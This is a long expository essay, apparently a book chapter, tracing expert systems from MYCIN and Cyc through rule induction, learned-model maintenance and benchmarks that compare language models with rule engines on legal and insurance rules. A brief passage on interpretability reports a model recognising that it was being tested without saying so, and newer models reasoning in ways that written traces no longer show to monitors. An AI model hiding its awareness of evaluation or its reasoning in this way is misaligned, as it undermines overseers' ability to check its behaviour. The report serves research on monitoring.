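Other sequences had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. If it tried Rule 535 before Rule 543, it would consider alcoholism before steroids. A student who took MYCIN's questions as a model of good diagnosis would therefore copy both deliberate choices and accidents, with no way to tell them apart. The uniform format made this worse, because rules meant mainly to control other rules looked the same as rules about medicine.

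The group could not fill these gaps just by asking its experts, because physicians often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. When they tried, they answered so slowly and tentatively that Clancey concluded they were not describing steps they consciously took. Experts had learned to go straight from the evidence to the conclusion.

Some of MYCIN's rules needed little justification, such as one that identified bacteria by their properties and another that relied on the fact that men do not become pregnant. Causal rules needed much more, because their justification depended on how a disease develops. Most of them concerned medical complications that are hard to describe in terms of anatomy and physiology.

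Recording reasons would help users and maintainers as well as students. A physician who could see that the tetracycline rule protects a child's teeth could decide when to override it. To make that decision itself, a program would also need to represent that saving a child's life matters more than the color of the child's teeth, which is so obvious that an expert would be unlikely to mention it.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

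In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to supply this kind of knowledge by entering everyday common sense into a computer by hand. He expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn more by reading. Lenat (1995) gives some of the statements his team entered: people have to be awake to eat, they cannot remember events that have not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By then the team had entered about a million such statements.

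*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is the fullest account by Cyc's defenders. To find knowledge worth entering, Cyc's staff looked for places where a writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. Readers can tell because they know that horses have heads, barns do not, and barns have roofs.

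The staff then made each statement as general as they could, so "horses have heads" became "animals have heads". In biological classification, listing every pair of different animals or plants among just the 10,000 most common kinds of living things would have taken about a hundred million rules. The staff instead added one especially useful general rule, to assume that two groups share no members unless one is a subgroup of the other.

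Cyc combines general statements to handle cases that nobody has described in advance. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step. To conclude that the person is smiling, Cyc can reason as follows:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
3. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy when they learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
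5. People smile when something makes them happy.

Only the third step is specific to daughters learning to walk. With another fact about accomplishments, the other steps could explain why a father smiles at a graduation. The builders of an ordinary expert system would have to foresee each situation or write similarly general rules.

Cyc's statements are true only most of the time, so a long chain of reasoning can reach a wrong answer even when every step is reasonable. For example, if six premises each held 95% of the time and their exceptions were unrelated, all six would hold at once only about 74% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge this risk. Cyc handles conflicts by finding arguments for and against an answer, and by limiting statements to contexts such as a particular period or culture.

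Cyc started with if-then rules like those of other expert systems, but by the late 1980s its developers had moved to a much more expressive logic that could represent statements about other statements, including what one person believes about another's intentions. The general program for reasoning in this logic was so slow that more than a million consecutive queries that reached it timed out, and the team turned it off around 2013.

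Cyc instead depended on specialized reasoning programs, of which it had 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One keeps a precomputed list of which places lie inside which others, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following a chain of locations. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical reactions. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, its developers often asked human experts how they did it faster and wrote another specialized program. So even with Cyc's general knowledge, its developers still had to do knowledge acquisition in each new field.

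In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. By 2023 it contained tens of millions of rules and other statements and had taken 2,000 person-years to build. In the 2025 essay *Cyc*, Liu puts the cost at $200 million. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, because their work was less coherent and they had more layers of management.

Cyc had some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could ask in ordinary language for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the program was supposed to explain why it had selected each patient. Developers first had to add medical information to Cyc and build a new interface. The application was useful, but much narrower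 than Lenat's original aim.

The assessments differ mainly over how much Cyc's internal abilities prove. Lenat and Marcus point out that Cyc can trace every step of an argument and identify the source of each fact. They thought trustworthy AI would need to combine something like Cyc with language models. Lenat had run the project for almost forty years, and their examples show what Cyc can do but not how often it succeeds on new questions. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed with Lenat that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge about the world, but treated how best to encode and use it as a separate question.

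Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity, and that the company's secrecy made its claims harder to assess. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is more sympathetic to reasoning with common sense, but it calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests Cyc's closed design as a possible cause. The evidence supports the critics on Lenat's larger goal, since Cyc never began the self-sustaining learning he had predicted. There is also no good public evidence that common sense made Cyc's commercial applications less brittle than other expert systems. Language models later learned much of this everyday knowledge from text, even though writers seldom state it outright.

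### Why companies abandoned their systems

Brittleness was a technical weakness, but it does not fully explain why so many companies stopped using expert systems. The most direct evidence comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995), which used a telephone survey to trace an important group of commercial applications from a 1987 catalog. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

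The short lives of many systems did not come from missing their technical or economic goals. Gill found four more important causes:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep its developers.
- The project had trouble moving from development to maintenance.
- The organization's priorities changed.

The survey is strong evidence that companies did not give up on expert systems simply because the systems did not work, but it cannot completely separate management problems from technical ones. A program can meet its targets on planned cases and still lose its users' trust when it gives absurd answers to unexpected ones. Losing a developer does more damage if nobody has recorded the reasons for the rules. The Hubble program's developers had trouble passing on a rule base within a year, and Gill's category of maintenance problems could include many similar cases.

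The figures also lack a comparison with ordinary business software. Companies replace accounting programs and databases too, so a third of expert systems thriving after five years may not be unusually low. Tracking conventional programs from the same companies over the same period would have made the figure easier to judge.

Some projects ended because the need for them disappeared. Bobrow and colleagues describe one at Xerox, where faults in one kind of computer disk were taking 30–50% of a repair group's resources. Researchers began building an expert system called Darn to diagnose the faults, worked on it for three months, and then paused for another three. By the time they returned, the company had replaced the disk and its several controller boards with a new disk that used a single board. Technicians could now swap the board, and return the disk to its manufacturer if that did not help,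 so Darn's knowledge was obsolete before anyone had put the system into regular use.

Other systems were nearly abandoned before they succeeded. Digital almost canceled R1 three times over its early mistakes. The oil-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements from oil wells. The first version ran on a computer that made it too slow and unwieldy, so the company rewrote it for a machine with a better display. The user interface took up 42% of the new program's code. The developers also learned late in the project that the expert who supplied the first rules worked very differently from many colleagues. A system could lose its users because it was slow, awkward or based on one person's habits, even if its rules covered the right cases.

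Publications from the same period also reported successes. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found descriptions of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut the time a task took from days to hours, minutes or seconds. Almost all the papers appeared from 1986 onward, so companies were still reporting new uses while some of the best-known suppliers were failing. The survey counted only systems that people chose to write about, and a paper describing a system in use in 1988 does not show that anyone was still using it in 1992. The total is therefore compatible with Gill's finding that most of the systems in his survey did not last.

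### The market for Lisp machines

Companies that sold expert-system technology also had problems. Many early tools were written in Lisp, which ran poorly on ordinary computers. Researchers at MIT built computers designed for Lisp, and two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), began selling such machines in the early 1980s. LMI charged about $100,000 for each of its first machines.

In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, Phillips (1999) used news reports and more than twenty interviews to reconstruct what happened to these companies. By 1986 the market for dedicated Lisp machines was worth about $200 million a year, and Symbolics had 58% of it. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. That year Symbolics was running out of new customers, and the price of its machines had fallen from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Texas Instruments stopped making its Lisp machines in 1991, and Symbolics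 filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

The main technical pressure on Symbolics came from cheaper general-purpose workstations. Lisp programmers were more productive on a Symbolics machine, but it cost about twice as much as a Sun workstation that could run Lisp software. General-purpose computers also kept improving because their manufacturers sold them to a much larger market. Symbolics made its situation worse by repeatedly changing management and holding ten-year leases on offices it no longer needed. It would have faced most of these problems even if its customers' expert systems had never given a wrong answer.

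The hardware market still had some connection with disappointing software. Phillips reports that publicity about AI led people to buy Symbolics machines without knowing what to do with them. Those customers were unlikely to buy another. Government research agencies were also important customers, and cuts to military AI funding in the late 1980s hurt both hardware and software suppliers.

The software companies often sold tools for building expert systems to customers who lacked the skills to use them. These customers then needed expensive consultants to interview experts and write the rules. Lisp programs were also hard to connect to a company's other software, which was one of the problems that had led NASA to write CLIPS. Phillips says this was why companies deployed very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s. Neuron Data, which started with standard programming languages, did better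 than suppliers that switched to them later.

*AI memories* gives more weight to faults in the technology itself. It reports that large collections of rules were hard to debug and maintain, and that the tools could not learn from data. The tools also assumed that experts already had the necessary rules in their heads, but Clancey's interviews with physicians give good reason to doubt this. Teknowledge, one of the most heavily promoted suppliers, used a demonstration with about 40 rules for choosing wine. When the analyst suggested something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources.

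These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Brittleness limited which jobs companies could safely give an expert system, and the cost of writing rules meant that only some of those jobs were worth automating. Companies then abandoned many systems that did their jobs well enough, because of poor integration, staff turnover and changing priorities. The collapse of the Lisp machine makers was mostly a separate event, but it reduced investment and made the whole field look less successful.

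### Where rule engines remained

Many suppliers survived by selling rules under another name. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, nobody called it AI anymore. By 1999, Neuron Data and the successor to the tools company Aion were both selling software for managing "business rules". According to *AI memories*, Neuron Data's business eventually became part of Fair Isaac, best known for credit scores.

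Others put a few rules inside a larger product. Ascent Technology, founded by MIT researchers in 1986, built a system that assigned aircraft to airport gates. Phillips says the expert-system component was small, but connecting it to the airline's other systems was a huge job. He reports that a later version saved Delta Air Lines $50,000–100,000 a day at its Atlanta hub. He does not explain how that figure was calculated, but Ascent later sold its software to several other airports.

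Rule engines are still common in administrative work. Insurers use them to check applications and claims, and benefits agencies use them to decide who is eligible for payments. Tax software applies rules about income and deductions, and hospital record systems warn physicians about dangerous drug combinations. Engines such as Drools and CLIPS are still maintained, although many organizations write their rules in ordinary code. The continued use of explicit rules shows that organizations find them worth keeping. It is weaker evidence that the rules are accurate, because a benefits agency may keep a faulty program for years if replacing it would be expensive.

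These jobs suit rules partly because they reduce the brittleness that McCarthy described. A law or an insurance contract already states much of the policy, so developers do not have to extract all of it from an expert's memory. An application form determines which facts the program receives. The organization can send a case to a clerk when no rule applies, or when an applicant ticks a box marked "other". A tax program has a much narrower job than a general medical adviser, and its users are less likely to ask it questions outside its field.

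Unstated assumptions remain a problem. Suppose a hospital has a rule that warns a physician whenever a patient is prescribed two drugs that can cause bleeding when taken together. The warning is useful when someone adds the second drug by mistake. It is much less useful when the patient has taken both for years under a specialist's supervision, but it appears in both cases. A physician who has dismissed twenty of these unneeded warnings in a morning may also dismiss a warning about a real mistake.

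## Learning from examples compared with writing rules

Clancey's physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, but they could decide how to treat a patient. *Rule induction* uses that ability directly. The builder asks an expert for decisions on a few hundred cases instead of for rules, and a program works out rules that reproduce those decisions.

### The soybean study

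In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky of the University of Illinois published the best-known comparison of the two methods. They built two rule bases for diagnosing soybean diseases, one from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they work and the other from cases that pathologists had diagnosed. The study covered 15 diseases and described each plant by 35 attributes, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. An induction program derived the second rule base from 290 cases, and the researchers then tested both rule bases on 340 others.

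Four past orders from the computer shop show roughly how such a program works.

| Order | Weight | Customer | Destination | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heavy | business | mainland | truck |
| 2 | heavy | private | island | ferry |
| 3 | light | business | mainland | courier |
| 4 | heavy | private | mainland | truck |

To find a rule for trucks, the program starts from one truck order, say order 1, and looks for combinations of its features that exclude every order with another carrier. "Heavy and mainland" and "heavy and business" both exclude orders 2 and 3, but the program keeps "heavy and mainland" because it also covers order 4. If some truck orders were still uncovered, it would start again from one of those. Without order 4, the examples would have provided no basis for choosing destination over customer type.

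The pathologists' rules needed a richer notation, because some symptoms mattered more than others. Michalski, Davis and colleagues give the rule for powdery mildew in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*. Three main conditions make up 80% of the score, and two supporting ones make up 20%. If a plant has abnormal leaves in August, with mildew on their upper surface, all the main conditions hold. If rainfall was normal instead of low, one of the two supporting conditions fails, and the score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The same plant scores 0.79 on the rule for downy mildew. The program lists every disease within 0.2 of the best score, so it reports powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative.

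| Result on 340 cases | Pathologists' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease listed first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease listed anywhere | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

Both rule bases nearly always listed the right disease somewhere, but the learned rules put it first in about 88 more cases.

In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie call it a regular finding that experts supply better examples than rules. They were answering a critic who asked why people who cannot explain their expertise should be better at choosing examples of it. They cite a 1976 soybean test in which an expert's rules were right 83% of the time and learned rules over 99%. That test came from the Illinois group too, so it is not independent support. Michie also declared that he was a director of the firm selling the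 induction program the critic had examined.

The soybean study compared two ways of getting knowledge from experts. Even the learned rules relied on people to choose the attributes and on pathologists to diagnose the training cases. The researchers also used experiments to choose a scoring method and a minimum score for each rule base. If they made these choices on the 340 test cases, both sets of results make the rules look somewhat better than they are.

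Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham later tried to reproduce the results for the pathologists' rules and could not, even for simple rules. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) passes on her notes. For one leaf disease, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. Edwards could not tell whether the pathologists' rule or the data was wrong. Her copy of the data was a variant of the original, and it listed 144 plants as having normal stems but also as having fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Her failure therefore casts more doubt on the exact figures than on which rule base did better.

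High scores on 15 diseases are also weak evidence of how well the rules would handle other diseases. The learned rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives, one of which requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, and doesn't mention the color purple. These conditions may separate the disease from the others in the data, but a new disease that affected only the seeds could get the same diagnosis.

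The study left out four other diseases, which had only 17 training cases between them. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Soybean (Large)* (1988), the usual explanation is that there were too few examples. A pathologist could have written a rule for each of these diseases. Uhrik (1982) pointed out in *PLANT/ds Revisited* that both rule bases had trouble with incomplete data.

Rules and examples can partly replace each other. Mooney (1993) gave a learning program incomplete soybean rules that were right in only half of cases, then trained it on examples. After 100 examples, it was about as accurate as a program that had started without rules and seen 200. Mooney had made the rules incomplete by deleting conditions from a set of learned rules. A real expert's rules can be wrong in other ways, so they might help less.

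### Why learning won in speech, vision and language

The soybean program could only combine attributes that people had defined, and someone had to look at each plant and enter the values. MYCIN relied on physicians and laboratories in the same way. With sound, images and ordinary text, most of the difficulty is in turning the raw input into useful attributes.

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. Almost anyone can recognize a cat in a photograph, but nobody can state which numbers indicate a cat, because the numbers change when the same cat is in shade or half hidden behind a chair. A rule based on whiskers would need further rules for recognizing whiskers.

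Victor Zue at MIT had become an expert at reading speech from spectrograms, which are charts of how strong each frequency is over time. *An Expert Spectrogram Reader* (Zue and Lamel, 1986) describes an attempt to turn this skill into a program. But a sound looks different depending on the speaker, the speed and the neighboring sounds, so rules for reading spectrograms need many exceptions. By the end of the 1980s, the leading speech recognition systems used statistical models that estimated these effects from recordings.

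Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported the decisive result in vision in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In a competition that allowed five guesses per photograph, it missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry. Both entries learned from examples, but the winning network also learned its own image features, while the runner-up used features that people had designed.

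Language models need even less preparation, because the next word in a text serves as the correct answer during training. They learned grammar this way, along with much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff entered by hand.

Learning from examples is less useful when someone has already written the rule down. A program could infer tax law from millions of past returns, but the law is already in print, and the program would also learn the mistakes in those returns.

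Rule induction can now use language models to go beyond a fixed list of attributes. In *RLIE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model read 20 examples at a time and propose rules in ordinary language for tasks such as spotting fake reviews. The model then judged whether each rule pointed to yes, pointed to no or did not apply in each training case. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gave each rule a weight. The researchers then gave the model the cases that the weighted rules had got most wrong, and it proposed new rules for them. The final set of at most ten rules was more accurate and stable than the alternatives they tried. A person can read all the rules, but the program still needs a language model to decide whether each one applies.

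### Five points of comparison

| | Written rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge comes from | What experts and documents state | Past cases and their recorded outcomes |
| How coverage grows | Someone writes another rule, even for a case nobody has seen yet | Someone collects more examples, which is hard for rare cases |
| How people correct an error | They edit a rule or add an exception, then look for side effects | They change the data or the training, which can alter other answers |
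| What people can inspect | Every rule, and a record of the ones that ran | All of a small model, but only parts of a large one, by indirect methods |
| How failure shows itself | Sometimes no rule applies, and sometimes the answer is confidently wrong | The model usually gives an answer, whether or not it has seen similar cases |

Learning saved much of the work of interviewing experts, but unstated assumptions and unexpected side effects came back in another form.

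### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A rule-induction program learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the episode in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

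The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. Suppose 20% of those with asthma would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the records would correctly predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma. If a hospital used that prediction to send them home, it would take away the treatment that had made their risk low. More records of the same kind would only make the model's estimate of 5% more precise.

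Like the asthma rule, MYCIN's rule about tetracycline depended on something it did not state. The physician who wrote the tetracycline rule could have explained what that was, but the asthma rule was learned from examples, so there was no author to ask.

The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. The researchers recommended a simpler, less accurate statistical formula for use with patients because they could not tell whether the network had learned the asthma pattern or other dangerous ones that nobody had noticed. They knew about the asthma pattern only because a different program had produced readable rules from the same data.

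Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate effect for each input and for some pairs of inputs, so that people can plot and check each one. It was about as accurate as the less readable methods they tried. It showed the asthma pattern again and also predicted lower risk for patients with chest pain or a history of heart disease. Recognizing these patterns as dangerous took medical knowledge as well as the plots. An expert could remove the asthma effect from the finished model. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, because a related input such as wheezing might take over its effect.

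### Maintenance debt

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, an influential 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the work of maintaining learned models. *Technical debt* is the extra work that a quick solution leaves for later. The paper sums up one cause of it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Suppose the computer shop trains a model to predict delivery times from two inputs, a parcel's weight in the catalog and its weight on the warehouse scale. The two nearly always agree, so training might split the effect between them:

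```
days = 1 + 0.1 × catalog weight + 0.1 × scale weight
```

For a 10-kilogram parcel, the model predicts 3 days. If the catalog switches to pounds, the parcel's catalog weight becomes 22 and the prediction rises to 4.2 days. If someone retrains the model without the catalog weight, the multiplier for the scale weight doubles to about 0.2, although the scale has not changed.

Switching the catalog weight to pounds would also cause errors in a rule base, but a maintainer could search for every rule that mentions that weight. XCON's power-supply rules show that such a search can miss side effects. The effects are even harder to trace in a learned model with thousands of inputs, because training can adjust all of its parameters together.

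Corrections can also depend on each other. A team in a hurry may leave a faulty model as it is and train a second model to adjust its output. If someone later improves the original model, the second one will still adjust for errors that no longer occur, and the final predictions may get worse. An exception in a ripple-down rule base similarly depends on the rule above it.

Sculley and colleagues argued from experience and did not measure the maintenance work. Their account still resembles what happened with XCON, where building the first version took far less work than maintaining it.

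### Changing conditions and targeted corrections

A learned model can also fail when new cases differ from its training examples, a change researchers call *distribution shift*. Test cases from the same collection as the training cases, as in the soybean study, may not reveal this weakness. In *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, Gaines and Compton modeled ten years of patient data month by month, which is closer to how a program receives cases in use.

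In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained for a single task with general models trained on much broader data. Both kinds turned an image into symbols, such as digits, and an ordinary program then computed the answer. On two of the tasks, adding a little noise to the images cut the specialized networks' accuracy by 21 and 11 percentage points, although people could still see the images clearly. The general models lost 6 points on each task. Broad training therefore made the systems less fragile but not immune to noise. The general models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may lose less.

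Broad training does not help with facts that change after training. If a tax rate changes, someone can edit one number in a rule base, but a language model has no single, labeled place where it stores the rate. *Model editing* methods try to alter a few weights so that one answer changes and the others stay the same. Earlier tests reported success rates above 90%, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that the rate fell below 40% when the edited models had to write their answers unaided. The earlier tests had supplied the correct answer word by word, so one wrong word could not affect the rest. The methods also failed badly after a thousand edits in a row. A company can instead put the current rate in the prompt or have the model look it up, but this leaves the old rate in the model.

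A change to a model's behavior is harder to confine than a change to a single fact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to anticipate how training will shape their behavior. A maintainer who edits a rule in an expert system may also miss side effects, but can at least read exactly what the edit changed.

### Looking inside a learned model

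*Interpretability* research studies a model's internal activity to find out how it produces its output. Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain a network fully by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they work together. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that over the past year the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which a Google DeepMind team had announced a year earlier. Both teams still work on interpretability, but they put less effort into the full explanation that would make a neural network as open to inspection as a rule base.

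*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for translating a language model's internal activity into text. The method trains two copies of the model. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

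Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model recognized a test without saying so, and independent methods supported the finding. However, the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so a fluent description may still contain invented details. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

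### Rule traces and stated reasons

A language model can also give reasons for its answers, but these are weaker evidence of how it reached them than a rule trace, the engine's record of the rules it ran. The model generates its reasons as more text, which may leave out something that affected the answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

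The difference matters to someone who wants to challenge a decision. Suppose a rule-based benefits program refuses a claim because it has the wrong date of birth. Its trace shows the date and the rule that used it, so the applicant knows what to correct. If a language model had made the decision, its explanation might include the same date, but the applicant could not be sure the date had caused the refusal without running the case again with the correct one.

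A trace explains little if the important mistake happened before the rules ran. In one of Stein and colleagues' tasks, a trained network extracted facts about a family from a short text, and a program used them to work out how two people were related. In one case, the network wrongly extracted that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program reached the correct answer from this false fact. A trace would show the program applying its rules properly. The researchers found that the trained system had not extracted the correct facts in any of the cases in this task that it got right and the general model got wrong.

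A trace also leaves out any reason that the rules leave out. For purple seed stain, it might show only that the leaves were normal and the seeds were abnormal but of normal size. A language model could explain that a fungus infects the seeds and discolors them. A student would probably learn more from that explanation, but it describes the disease, not how the program made its diagnosis.

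## Language models and rule engines applying the same rules

Insurers, tax offices and immigration services usually have written rules, but a rule engine can apply them only after someone has translated them into a formal language. A language model can read the original text and the facts of a case and answer directly, which would save the work of encoding the rules and keeping the encoded version correct. In 2026, researchers measured how often models answer correctly and found that accuracy depends heavily on how long the rules are and how they combine.

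### The British Nationality Act as a program

The best-known early attempt to encode a law dates from the summer of 1983. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and described the work in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). They chose this act partly because it was fairly self-contained and too new for court decisions to have complicated it.

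Its first section gives citizenship to anyone born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect, if their mother or father was a citizen or settled there at the time. The first half of that section became roughly this rule:

```
x is a British citizen
   IF    x was born in the UK on date y
   AND   y is on or after the date the act took effect
   AND   z is a parent of x
   AND   z was a British citizen on date y
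```

The program chained backward from a question about a person's citizenship and asked the user for facts such as the place of birth. The simplest way to treat a vague term like "good character" was to leave it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

Turning even this orderly text into rules took trial and error. The first rules concluded only that someone was a citizen. The third subsection then turned out to apply to people who were not citizens under the first two, so the programmers had to record which subsection had made someone a citizen, and when. Under later sections, a man is the father of only his legitimate children, but marrying the mother can make a child legitimate afterwards. Whether he counted as a parent could therefore depend on the date, so the programmers had to change every rule that mentioned parents. Someone who gives the act to a language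 model avoids this rewriting, but the model has to connect the same distant sections every time it decides a case.

Exceptions were another problem. The act treats an abandoned newborn found in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog handles this by treating anything it cannot prove as false, a method called *negation as failure*. If the program cannot show that the infant was born abroad or had no qualifying parent, it treats the infant as a citizen. The method suits this clause but can go wrong elsewhere. If a parent's settlement papers are missing, for example, the program will conclude that the parent was not settled. *The Treatment*, a later paper that draws on the same program, points out that negation as failure adds an "only if" to every definition, whether or not anyone intended it.

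A language model applying rules also has to treat missing facts correctly. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests this by giving models the same facts, rule and statement in three versions that differ only in how to treat missing information. When unstated facts count as unknown, the correct answer to the paper's worked example is "unknown", whereas Prolog would have treated the statement as false.

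Sergot and colleagues never meant their program for regular use and tried it on only a limited number of cases. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a later review, notes that the program left users to interpret vague terms, although only courts and tribunals can settle what those terms mean.

### Working through a nested exception

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) returns to the same act to compare language models with a rule engine. It focuses especially on nested exceptions, where a policy covers something unless B applies, but C can override B.

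One of their examples is an insurance policy for construction projects. The policy never pays to repair a defective part, but it covers other property that the part damages when it fails. *Access damage* is harm to sound property that builders have to break through to reach the defect. Here the policy adds one exception to another:

1. The policy does not cover access damage,
2. unless the project is worth at least £100 million,
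3. but even then it does not cover access damage if the defect was in the design,
4. unless the project is worth at least £500 million.

| Project value | Defect | Line that decides | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | workmanship | 1 | no |
| £200 million | materials | 2 | yes |
| £200 million | design | 3 | no |
| £500 million | design | 4 | yes |

A programmer can turn the four lines into one condition, which leaves out the policy's other requirements, such as reporting the damage in time:

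```
IF    the project is worth at least £100 million
AND   (the defect is not in the design
       OR the project is worth at least £500 million)
THEN  the policy covers the access damage
```

A rule engine checks every part of this condition for every claim. A reader who stops at line 3 would wrongly refuse the last claim in the table. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused that claim, though it accepted the same claim for a project worth £800 million.

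### Scores at different depths

The benchmark has 225 scenarios from four sets of rules. Two sets cover real requirements for British naturalization. The third is an invented law about spacecraft crews. The fourth is the insurance policy, whose wording is also invented but follows clauses used in the London market. Each model received the full text of the rules, the facts as labeled values, and a plain instruction to decide the case. It answered three times, and the majority answer counted. Some models were tested on only part of the benchmark.

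| Rules | Structure | Scenarios | Correct in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of life in the UK | One level of alternatives | 56 | All models tested: 100% |
| English language | Two levels of alternatives | 43 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6: 100%; GPT-5-mini: 98%; GPT-5-nano: 49% |
| Spacecraft crew | Three-level exception chain | 68 | GPT-5.4: 100%; Sonnet 4.6: 91%; Opus 4.6: 90%; GPT-5-mini: 75% |
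| Construction insurance | Five-level exception chain | 58 | GPT-5.4: 97%; GPT-4.1-mini: 79% |

The rule engine answered all 225 correctly, but this does not show that it applies the law correctly. Simpson and colleagues define a correct answer as one that agrees with their own formal rules, and the engine runs those rules. If they had misread the law, the engine would still have scored 100%. Handschuh and colleagues call this kind of test "circular evaluation", because the developers being measured also supply the right answers. Simpson and both colleagues also work for Aethis, which sells the engine, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

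The models' scores are more informative, but only if the expected answers are right. An immigration solicitor at Aethis wrote the naturalization scenarios. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance scenarios, and no insurance professional checked them.

Under the spacecraft law, a pilot needs 500 flight hours and a license. Anyone aged 60 or over is exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt at any age. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no license therefore meets the requirement, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 answered no in all three runs. They seem to have treated the 1,000-hour exemption as if it depended on age.

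Opus 4.6 failed seven spacecraft scenarios in March, and when Simpson and colleagues ran each one ten times, all 70 answers were wrong. When they told the model to consider each exemption separately, wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but the model also gave 20 wrong approvals, so its score fell from 61 to 44 out of 68. They tried only one such prompt systematically, so another might have worked better.

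### Changes under the same model names

A month later they retested some of the models under the same names. They also added 16 insurance scenarios and the newer Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68/68 | not tested | 56/58 | 74/74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61/68 | 67/68 | not tested | 74/74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62/68 | 60/68 | not tested | 72/74 |
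| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68/68 | not tested | 74/74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | not tested | 46/58 | 65/74 |

Most scores rose in April, and three models answered every insurance scenario correctly. The results also weaken the idea that depth alone causes the errors. Sonnet 4.6 got 97% on the five-level insurance policy but only 88% on the three-level spacecraft law. This may be partly because 20 of the spacecraft scenarios were written after the team had seen which cases models got wrong.

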